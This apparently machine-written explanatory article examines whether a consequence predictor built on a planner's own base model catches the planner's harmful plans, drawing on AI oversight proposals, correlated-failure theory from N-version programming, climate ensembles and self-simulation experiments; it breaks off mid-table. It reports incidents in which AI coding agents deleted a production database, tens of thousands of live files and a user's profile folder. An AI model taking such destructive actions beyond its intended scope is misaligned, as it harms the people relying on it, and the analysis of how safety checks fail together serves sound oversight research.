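# Whether a consequence predictor built on the planner's own base model catches the planner's mistakes

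## Planners, consequence predictors and blind spots

A consequence predictor is a model or program that forecasts what a proposed action would do before anyone carries it out. Developers pair it with a planner, the AI model that proposes the action, so that a person or an automatic rule can use the forecast to stop a harmful plan. In many designs both parts are large language models, and in some they are the same model. The same mistake about the model's surroundings may then produce both a harmful plan and a wrong forecast of its result. How often that happens depends on how much the two parts share and on the kind of mistake.

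Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and the model picks up most of its factual knowledge at this stage. The result is called the base model. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and they usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some measure. They can turn one base model into a chat assistant, a coding agent and a safety filter, which all share the same pretraining. A model family is the set of models from one developer that share a line of pretraining and design, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models.

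### Proposal, forecast, approval

The check runs in a fixed order. The planner receives a goal and a description of the current state, and it writes a proposed action. The predictor receives the state and the action, and it writes what would follow. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then approves the action, rejects it or sends it back for revision. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of predictors that work in text, write the middle step as a function:

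ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the candidate action, and ŝₜ₊₁ is a description of the predicted next state, such as a web page, terminal output or a user's reply. Some systems use the forecast to decide whether to allow a single action. Others rank several candidate actions by their predicted results, or return low-scoring candidates to the planner with the reasons for their scores. A wrong forecast can let a bad action through or block a good one.

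Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, treats planning and forecasting as two conditional predictions that one model can make. With h for the history so far and g for the goal, the planner supplies π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a. The predictor supplies p(o′ | h, a), the probability of each next observation o′ once the action is fixed. The forecast doesn't depend on the goal, so it isn't made to complete a task, which is part of the case for letting one model do both jobs. But both predictions draw on what the same model has learned, so a false belief that shaped the plan can also shape the forecast.

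Suppose a company asks an agent to cut the cost of its database storage. The agent finds two years of snapshots, which are copies of the database at particular moments, and plans to delete every one older than thirty days. It believes this is safe because an internal documentation page describes a nightly job that copies each snapshot to a separate archive. But the job stopped running when the company moved to a new cloud provider two years ago, and nobody corrected the page. The archive is empty. A correct forecast of the plan would be that no copy of the older data will remain. A forecast based on the planner's belief would be that the storage bill will fall and the archive will keep the old data.

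The example is invented, but similar mistakes have happened. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, and by its own later account had guessed that deleting a storage volume there would affect only staging. The cloud provider kept the backups on the same volume, so the command deleted those too. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, another agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook Windows junctions (pointers to folders stored elsewhere) for ordinary folders. It followed them into the live files and deleted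 about 48,000 in under two minutes. In both cases the command worked, but the agent was wrong about what it would affect.

### Where the separate predictor comes from

Proposals to separate forecasting from planning come largely from AI safety research, and they differ in how much separation they call for. Eric Drexler's open agency model is an alternative to a single opaque agent that plans and acts on its own. In it, generative models produce a range of plans, critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen steps within fixed budgets and deadlines. Drexler states that large models of any capability could fill any or all of these roles, so a planner and a critic that share every weight would still fit his description.

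In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, separated three tasks: learning a model of the world from scientific data, planning against that model, and acting. People would review the world-model piece by piece, and a formal checker would prove bounds on how a plan performs relative to it. The forecast would then draw on knowledge from outside any planner's weights. But according to a footnote, the central planning algorithm would also get all its information from the world-model, so an error in the model would reach both the plan and the proof.

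The architecture partly addresses this by using a set of candidate models as its world-model and requiring a plan to be acceptable under all of them. In the snapshot case, one candidate in which the nightly job is not running would be enough to rule out the plan. The protection fails if every candidate has the job running. Dalrymple has since marked the draft as largely outdated and replaced it with a later programme, Safeguarded AI.

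The third proposal is Scientist AI, a predictor with no goals described by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It only estimates how probable an answer is, given a question and some context. As a guardrail on another AI, it would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and block the action if the estimate passes a threshold. Because it considers several explanations of the data, it could in principle assign some probability to a backup job being broken.

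The Scientist AI proposal is to fine-tune an existing frontier model in the short term and train a predictor from scratch in the long term. The fine-tuned model could be a relative of the planner. Training from scratch is meant to produce a predictor without hidden goals, by avoiding the risks of reinforcement learning and the tendency of pretrained models to imitate people. This argument doesn't depend on whether the predictor would also make different factual mistakes from the planner, and the proposal allows one instance of Scientist AI to guard another. It does require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the guarded system can't easily get around it. That requirement is easy to confuse with independence, since a stronger predictor may catch more errors simply because it is stronger.

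### Blind spots and lapses

A blind spot is a false or missing belief about the world that leads the planner to propose a bad plan and that the same model does not correct with more thought. A lapse is an error the planner makes despite having the knowledge to avoid it. Here, a model's "beliefs" are the assumptions behind its answers and plans, and its "knowledge" is what it can produce when asked in some fair way.

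In the version above, the snapshot plan comes from a blind spot, because nothing in the planner's weights or in the files it has opened contradicts the documentation. It would be a lapse if the files the agent read an hour earlier had included an error log from the nightly job with the line "destination not found". The planner would then have had the information and failed to use it. If asked directly what the deletion would do, the same model would have a fair chance of connecting the log to the plan. In the original version there is no such log, and ten repeated forecasts would probably all describe an archive that does not exist.

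A mishap from August 2026 looks more like a lapse, though the only evidence is one user's post, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. The agent made a backup, concluded that it had put the copy in the wrong place, and deleted what it took for the misplaced copy but was actually the user's whole profile folder. The agent's explanation was "Sorry, typo," but the confusion seems to have come from a Unix-style path, "/c/Users/", which on that system is another way to write "C:\Users\". A model that writes shell commands could almost certainly explain that convention if someone asked.

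In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) measured a version of this distinction for factual questions. They separated wrong answers that a model gives because it lacks the fact from wrong answers that it gives despite having it, and found the second kind across models and datasets. They also found that different models go wrong on different examples, which is a first reason to think a second model might help.

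In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures, from tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model stores a fact, they gave it the source text up to where the fact appears and asked it to supply the missing piece. To test whether the model can recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions, two in each direction (which club hosted the band's first gig, and which band played its first gig at the club). They counted the fact as known only if the model answered each of the four questions correctly in most of its attempts.

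The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 or 12% when they reasoned. For models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not stored. More computation in a second look by the same model therefore mainly helps it recall facts it has already stored.

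Some of the remaining failures may need a different question rather than more reasoning. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer as a cue. For answers of more than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on the English benchmarks, while random or wrong cues did not help. A predictor would not have the right first token, so a fairer test is the one in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which treats a fact as accessible if the model gets it right under some equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting, without hints. Models can also find it easier to recognize a fact than to recall it. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models did worse when a question reversed the order in which the source text gave the fact, but this gap mostly disappeared when the right answer was among multiple-choice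 options. A forecast may work in a similar way, by presenting a specific claim ("the archive will keep the old data") to a model that would not have raised it.

This evidence partly supports using a shared model. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall a stored fact, so the same weights could in principle correct most of its mistakes on this test. But the test used encyclopedia facts, which pretraining covers best. An agent's dangerous beliefs often concern local facts, such as whether a company's backup job still runs, and the share of true blind spots could be far higher for those.

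Real errors can also combine both. The PocketOS agent did not know that its command would reach beyond staging and could not have worked this out by reflection, but it could have noticed that it was guessing. A predictor with the same gap in its knowledge might have stopped the plan just by warning that the scope of the deletion was unknown and the loss might be permanent.

### Degrees of sharing

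Li and colleagues describe three ways to couple a predictor to a planner. The tightest uses one language model for both roles, with different prompts, and includes self-simulation, in which the planner forecasts the outcome of its own action. This takes little compute, and the two roles cannot come to describe a state differently. To flag a problem with the snapshot plan, such a predictor would need something the planner had but did not use. This could be the error log, or the general knowledge that backup jobs can fail without notice and that a careful administrator tests an archive before deleting the originals. Language models' training data includes plenty of such advice. But the predictor cannot report that the archive is empty if neither its training nor its input contains that fact. According to the survey, when a developer only prompts a frozen model to forecast, the forecasts are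 limited by what the base model already knows.

In the looser arrangement, the planner and predictor share a backbone, which is most of the network, but each has its own prompt or adapter (a small set of added weights). Role-specific training can then give the predictor data that the planner was never trained on. Transition data, which records a state, an action taken in it, and the state that followed, is the natural choice. A predictor trained on many deletions followed by failed restores might flag the snapshot plan even though it shares the planner's base model. The drawback is having to balance two training objectives on one network.

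Fully separate models avoid that conflict. Developers can improve each on its own, and one predictor can serve many planners if they all describe states in the same terms. But two fine-tuned copies of one base model also count as separate models, and because they share its pretraining, they may share every gap in what it learned. A cross-family check uses a predictor from a different model family than the planner's, so the pretraining differs too. Its value depends on how often the two models fail on the same cases. In the snapshots example, a model from another developer might be more likely to flag old documentation as unreliable. But if it receives only the page the planner received, both models work from the same false sentence, and the shared error comes from the input.

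A further degree of separation depends on the predictor's knowledge more than its weights. The predictor can learn from recorded outcomes in the company's own systems, run a simulator, or query the live environment before it answers. Even a short script with no general intelligence could list the archive's contents and find it empty. But the separate source must be current. A predictor that learned from records made before the move to the new provider, when the nightly job always ran, would wrongly forecast that the copies are safe.

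## How much a second predictor is worth when errors coincide

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans, 50 of them harmful, and a consequence predictor forecasts the result of each. In earlier tests, the predictor passed 10% of harmful plans as harmless. If it does as well on this planner's plans, it stops 45 of the harmful ones and lets 5 through. But if it passes 60% of this planner's harmful plans, it stops only 20 and lets 30 through.

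The 60% is the predictor's conditional miss rate, the share of the planner's bad plans that the predictor also passes as harmless:

m = P(predictor passes the plan | the planner proposed it and it is harmful)

If a share h of N plans is harmful, then N × h × m harmful plans get through.

A predictor can have a low miss rate overall but a high one on harmful plans that this planner would propose. Suppose the earlier tests used 1,000 harmful plans from many sources, and this planner might have proposed only 100 of them, such as deletions that rely on an outdated documentation page. A predictor that misses 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 900 has an overall miss rate of 10%. So does one that misses 10 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because most plans are harmless. In a separate set of 1,000 plans, 50 of them harmful, a predictor that passes 30 harmful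 plans and makes no other mistake is 97% accurate. So is one that passes only 5 harmful plans but raises 25 false alarms.

The two models' separate error rates don't determine how many errors they share. If each misjudges 10% of the same set of cases, the predictor might fail on all of the planner's errors or on none of them. A predictor with a higher overall error rate can therefore be the better choice. One that misses 20% of harmful plans of every kind lets through 10 of this planner's 50, while the predictor that had half that miss rate in the earlier tests lets through 30.

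### Why independently built checkers fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Early advocates expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the versions will usually fail together more often than they would by chance, even if the teams don't influence each other.

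Their argument rests on the fact that some cases are harder than others. They wrote about programs, but the mathematics applies equally to predictors that check plans. For a case x, let θ(x) be the share of all the checkers that developers might build that would fail on x. Now pick two checkers at random. On a given case they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over the cases that come up gives E[θ²], and by the definition of variance:

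P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives E[θ]². Because the variance is never negative, the true probability that both fail is at least that high, and it equals E[θ]² only if every case that comes up is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of harmful plans are easy to recognize, with θ = 0.02, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.6. A randomly chosen checker misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 7.8% of them. If failures were independent, two checkers would both miss 0.078² = 0.6% of the plans. They actually both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.64%, about six times as many. Once one checker has missed a plan, the other misses it 47% of the time (3.64 / 7.8), because the first miss raises the chance that the plan is a hard one from 10% to 77%.

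A planner that proposes a harmful plan has usually failed to see the harm, so it is in effect the first checker to miss it. If planner and predictor were two independent draws from the same population, this predictor would miss 7.8% of harms overall and 47% of the harms the planner missed. Treating the planner as a checker assumes that harms that are hard to notice while planning are also hard to notice while forecasting. This is plausible for a false belief about a backup job. It is less plausible when a planner overlooks a side effect because it is concentrating on the goal, since a predictor that has to describe the outcome may notice the side effect at once.

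Even highly reliable checkers can fail on the same inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which no program fails on the easiest 99% of inputs. The average program fails on 0.58% of all inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, so when one fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too. When failures are rare, nearly all of them fall on hard inputs, where a second program is likely to fail as well.

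Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect, and with a majority vote it can even raise the miss rate. For the easy and hard plans above, Eckhardt and Lee's formula for a majority of N versions gives a miss rate of 7.8% for one checker, 6.6% for three and 6.8% for five. With more checkers the rate climbs towards 10%, because a large group in which each member fails on 60% of the hard plans will almost always vote the wrong way on them. If any single checker can block a plan, the miss rate falls to 2.2% with three checkers and 0.8% with five, but false alarms increase because each extra checker can also block harmless plans.

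### Checkers with different hard cases

The result changes if the two checkers come from different development methods, so that a case can be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The chance that both checkers fail is then:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

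A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one checker tend to be easy for the other, the two fail together less often than independent checkers would.

Suppose each checker has its own set of hard cases, which make up 10% of harmful plans, and misses 60% of those and 2% of the rest. Both checkers then miss 7.8% of harmful plans overall, and only the overlap between their hard cases varies.

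| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Both miss the plan | B's miss rate on plans that A misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

If two checkers, A and B, have the same hard cases, B's miss rate on the plans A misses is the 47% given earlier. Chance would produce an overlap of 10%, and B's miss rate on those plans would then equal its rate on all harmful plans. With no overlap, B does better on A's misses than on harmful plans in general. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming such a negative covariance for a real system. They expected any real difference in method to give some benefit over two checkers built the same way, if the individual failure rates stay the same.

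Those rates often change. Suppose the alternative to a second checker of type A is less capable, but its misses are independent of A's. It beats the second A only if it misses fewer than 47% of harmful plans. A fairly crude independent check can therefore be worth more than a careful related one, but not if it misses half of all harmful plans.

Checking a plan is more like ordinary software testing, where methods are used to find faults in a single program. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same equations to such methods in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If a tester runs one method twice, the second run finds fewer of the remaining faults than independence would suggest, because those faults are mostly ones the method is bad at finding. A different method may be good at finding them. They also point out that finding many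 faults is not the same as making a program more reliable, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The conditional miss rate has a similar weakness because it counts all harmful plans equally, however severe the harm. A predictor that catches 45 wasteful plans and misses 5 that wipe out a database has a miss rate of 10%.

Both sets of equations treat the checkers as separate draws, so they don't account for a shared base model. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) examines what happens when developers share an education, reference books or corrections to the specification. A shared base model is a much stronger link of that kind, and its effect depends on why models fail on the hard cases.

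Checkers' 60% failure rate on the hard plans could come from lapses or from blind spots. If the failures are lapses, each model might miss such a plan 60% of the time, whatever its base. Two models with the same base would then both miss it 36% of the time, and the conditional miss rate would stay at 47%. If the failures are blind spots, 60% of base models might have learned the false belief, and every model built from one of them would miss the plan. Two models with the same base would then both miss it 60% of the time, which raises the conditional miss rate to 77%. For two models with separately trained bases, the rate would remain 47%. In this example, changing the base model lowers the conditional miss rate by 30 percentage points if the errors are blind spots and has no effect if they are lapses.

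Salako and Strigini also describe a benefit of sharing. When a project manager corrects an error in the specification and tells every team, each version becomes less likely to fail, though the correction may also spread the manager's own misreading to all of them. The net effect depends on both changes. Similarly, a planner and predictor that read the same company documentation would both benefit from a correction to the page about the nightly backup job and be misled by a new mistake in it.

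### The Knight-Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on how much difficulty varies in practice. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. For each input, it produced 241 yes-or-no results, the last of which was the launch decision.

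The students received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference program's.

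Six of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 if failures were independent. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence.

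The counts for pairs of programs from the two universities also yield conditional failure rates. These range from 0 to 100%, so an average would describe none of the following pairs well. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall. When program 20 failed, program 8 also failed about 35% of the time. Program 24 failed on 260 inputs, and no Virginia program failed on any of them.

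The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of 180 degrees but forgot the angle of zero, or the reverse. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. In planner and predictor terms, they look like blind spots that several people acquired separately.

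Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a co-inventor of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called the student programmers' work a "casual programming process" and argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the development rules too lax. They said their own experiments, with stricter methods, had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. The UCLA study that critics cited most, with six programs in six languages, had counted identical faults but had not reported a test of whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed in a way close to UCLA's, had tested for independence and also rejected it.

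The reply convincingly defends the experiment's claim, which was only that independence did not hold for this problem. It doesn't show that a stricter process would have left the number of shared failures unchanged. Knight and Leveson said that testing this would need controlled experiments, which nobody had run.

Another objection matters more for plan checks. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority fail in the same way. If they fail in different ways, the disagreement at least exposes the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which must keep working has failed if it produces no answer, and that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave the same outcome. That is a fair response for an aircraft's flight controls, but a plan check can usually stop and ask a person. A predictor that is wrong about a plan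 in a different way from the planner may therefore still help catch the mistake. If it wrongly forecasts that deleting old snapshots will interrupt the live database, someone will check the plan.

Voting also helped, despite the shared failures. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If three programs with the same failure rate had failed independently, a majority would have been wrong on about 1.5 inputs in a million. Littlewood and colleagues caution that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

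Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The main cause was again a geometry error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

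Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without that program, the average single program failed about 173 times. No group of three failed more than 419 times. But a sizeable cluster of programs, from different agent systems and in different languages, failed on nearly the same few hundred inputs, so a vote within that cluster prevents almost none of those failures. All the programs implemented one specification, so the result is weak evidence of how often the same models would make the same mistake about a company's database.

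### Climate models that share code

Climate science has a longer record of forecasts from institutes that work separately. Its models are programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land, and researchers commonly average the projections of many of them. The average is most informative if the models' estimates are independent. But research groups share literature, ways of representing physical processes and evaluation data, as Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*.

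Climate models also share code. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the temperature and rainfall patterns they produce, and the groups matched the models' histories. Resemblances appeared among models from the same institution, successive versions of a model, and models from different places that used the same atmospheric component. *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found the same dependence in the next generation, along with better agreement with observations, so a model can become more accurate and remain closely related to the others. A 2022 manuscript by Kuma and colleagues, *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reports that the problem grew in the generation after that, partly because single models contributed more runs.

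In *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, Brands compared how models misrepresent recurring regional weather patterns and found that models with similar atmospheric components often had similar patterns of error. This is more relevant than similar output, which would not be a problem on its own because two accurate models should agree.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models a collection is really worth. A textbook formula gives a feel for the answer, though it is simpler than a full analysis of climate output. If the errors of n models all have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, then averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent models:

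n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 24 models and an error correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent models is about 7. With a correlation of 0.5 it is just under 2, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2. Pennell and Reichler studied 24 actual climate models and found by two different methods that the effective number was much smaller than 24. Removing models from the same centre did not fully solve the problem, because there were similarities across all of them. Likewise, the fact that a predictor comes from a different developer is weak evidence that its errors are different. However, language models have different things in common than climate models do, so the amount of overlap has to be measured on language models.

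### Measures of shared error in language models

Researchers who compare language models seldom have a collection of one planner's harmful plans, so they usually measure how much two models' mistakes overlap on the same benchmark questions. The simplest measure is agreement when both err, which is the share of questions both models get wrong on which they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time, so the baseline is one third. This measure leaves out how often the models go wrong together. Two models might always agree when both err, yet both err on only 5 of the 50 questions that one of them gets wrong.

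Error consistency fills that gap. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe how it works. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. Two accurate models will often both be right by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement to expect from their accuracies, acc₁ and acc₂:

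c_exp = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁)(1 − acc₂)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the models are right and wrong on the same questions as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always are.

k can move in the opposite direction to the conditional rate. If model 1 makes 50 errors on 1,000 questions and model 2 makes 60, 30 of them on the same questions as model 1's, then k is 0.52 and model 2 fails on 60% of model 1's errors. If model 2 instead makes 200 errors, including all 50 of model 1's, k falls to 0.35, although model 2 now catches none of model 1's errors. k falls because model 2's 150 other errors lower the agreement between the two models.

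Anyone who knows both accuracies can undo this. With e₁ and e₂ for the two error rates, a little algebra gives:

P(model 2 errs | model 1 errs) = e₂ + k(1 − c_exp) / (2e₁)

With 30 shared errors, this gives the 60%. If a paper reports k and both accuracies for the same questions, readers can therefore calculate a conditional error rate for those questions, even if the paper doesn't state one.

Goel and colleagues saw two further gaps in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. Their alternative is CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, with which they found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. For a question x with options oᵢ, let p₁(oᵢ) and p₂(oᵢ) be the probabilities that the two models give to each option. The observed agreement is the chance that they would pick the same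 option if each drew its answer from those probabilities, averaged over the set D of questions:

c_obs^p = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σᵢ p₁(oᵢ) p₂(oᵢ)

For the agreement to expect by chance, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and let |O(x)| be the number of options:

c_exp^p = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (1/|D|) Σₓ 1/(|O(x)| − 1)

CAPA then has the same form as error consistency:

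κ_p = (c_obs^p − c_exp^p) / (1 − c_exp^p)

Suppose every question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, κ_p is 0.28.

CAPA also has limitations. Two identical models that split their probability evenly between two options have an observed agreement of only 0.5, the same as two unrelated models that guess. The expected agreement is also calculated as if each model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. On many questions, one wrong option is much more tempting than the rest, so unrelated models would both choose it and raise the score.

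A related problem is that CAPA and error consistency both calculate their chance level as if every question were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that the two independently built checkers from the earlier example, each with a miss rate of 7.8%, would have an error consistency of 0.42 purely because some plans are harder than others. So although a positive score is good evidence that errors coincide, it is poor evidence that shared training is the reason. This matters to a developer considering another model family, because switching can't help with cases that are hard for every family.

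Even a perfect measure of overlap on benchmark questions would differ from the conditional miss rate. Error consistency and CAPA have the same value whichever model is the planner, but the conditional miss rate can change greatly when the models swap roles, as it did for programs 8 and 20. Both measures also count mistakes that have no counterpart among harmful plans, such as a false alarm about a safe plan. And on a benchmark, both models answer the same question, whereas a planner chooses one action from many and the predictor judges only that action. This selection can make shared errors more frequent than they are on a fixed set of questions.

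A direct measurement needs enough harmful plans from the planner itself, and a way to identify them without relying on either model. If a predictor passes 30 of 50 harmful plans, the 95% confidence interval for its conditional miss rate runs from about 46% to 74%. A planner that writes one harmful plan in 10,000 would have to write about half a million plans to supply those 50. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very low failure rates, experiments can't justify the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. Developers can get more harmful plans by setting tasks with deliberate traps, such as a false documentation page, but the rate they measure then depends on which traps they thought of.

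## Self-simulation: the planner forecasts its own actions

Self-simulation only requires prompting the planner a second time to predict what its proposed action would do, with no extra training or simulator. In most systems that use it, the forecasts help choose among several candidate actions, a pattern Li and colleagues call propose-simulate-score.

The standard example is WebDreamer, an agent for websites introduced by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* In its basic version, OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every role, and each step of a task runs as follows:

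1. The model sees the task and a screenshot of the current page, and proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box.
2. It drops the candidates that are clearly irrelevant.
3. For each remaining candidate, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
4. It reads each description and rates the result as completing the task (1), on the right track (0.5) or wrong (0). The system averages the ratings over several forecasts of the same action.
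5. The system carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page that follows, and starts again.

Agents forecast because they can't undo many actions on real websites, such as placing an order. This means they can't explore by trying each option and returning to where they started.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent, which acts without simulating anything. WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, which uses privately hosted test sites, from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on Mind2Web-Live. The last gain is only 5 of 104 tasks, so the consistency across benchmarks is more convincing than any one result. On VisualWebArena, an agent that actually tried actions and backtracked reached 26.2% but took about four times as long as WebDreamer.

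Forecasting two or three steps ahead helped less than forecasting one. The model tended to forecast actions that suited the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. The forecasts for different candidate actions then all looked plausible, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

### What the ablation leaves open

To test whether the forecasts mattered, Gu and colleagues removed step 3 and had the model rate the actions alone. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than the reactive agent and clearly worse than the full system. They concluded that simulation plays a crucial role.

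But removing the simulation removes both the prediction and the other text the scorer would read about each candidate action. That text could improve the ratings even if the forecast were wrong, for example by stating what the action is for or repeating something the agent saw several steps earlier.

Earlier results are also hard to explain if prediction is what helps. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to pick the right one of ten actions on a web page. It succeeded 53% of the time from the current page alone and 73% when it also saw the true result of each action. The planner's own forecasts brought no such gain in a test with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as planner. The agent completed 18.0% of 200 tasks without forecasts, 17.5% with forecasts from GPT-4o-mini itself, and 22.0% with forecasts from a predictor fine-tuned on recorded outcomes. A separate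 fine-tuned model did the scoring in these runs, so they don't show what happens when one model plans, forecasts and scores.

### A test with placebo notes

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, supplied the missing controls. They kept a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and changed only the note that the scorer reads beside each candidate:

nₖ = L(h, aₖ)

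sₖ = E[r | h, aₖ, nₖ]

Here h is the task and the history so far, aₖ is the k-th candidate, and nₖ is its note. The score sₖ is the average of the ratings r from 1 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. In self-simulation, L is the same model's forecast of what the agent would observe next. Without lookahead, the note is empty.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent moves around a house and does chores, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine. Its rules are formal, so a planning program can calculate the shortest way to finish from any state. Each of the 1,590 decisions, taken from 267 games, offered four actions: the program's choice, two other possible actions, and one that was impossible at that point, such as taking an object from a cabinet the agent had left. A choice counted as correct if none of the other three actions led to a shorter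 solution. Random guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

Chen and Chen tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which they call Llama-8B, Qwen-27B and Gemma-31B. The number before the B is each model's size in billions of parameters. The first row below shows accuracy without notes, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
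|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral filler of the same length as the forecast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| The purpose of the action, with no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own forecast | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| The model's forecast for another candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
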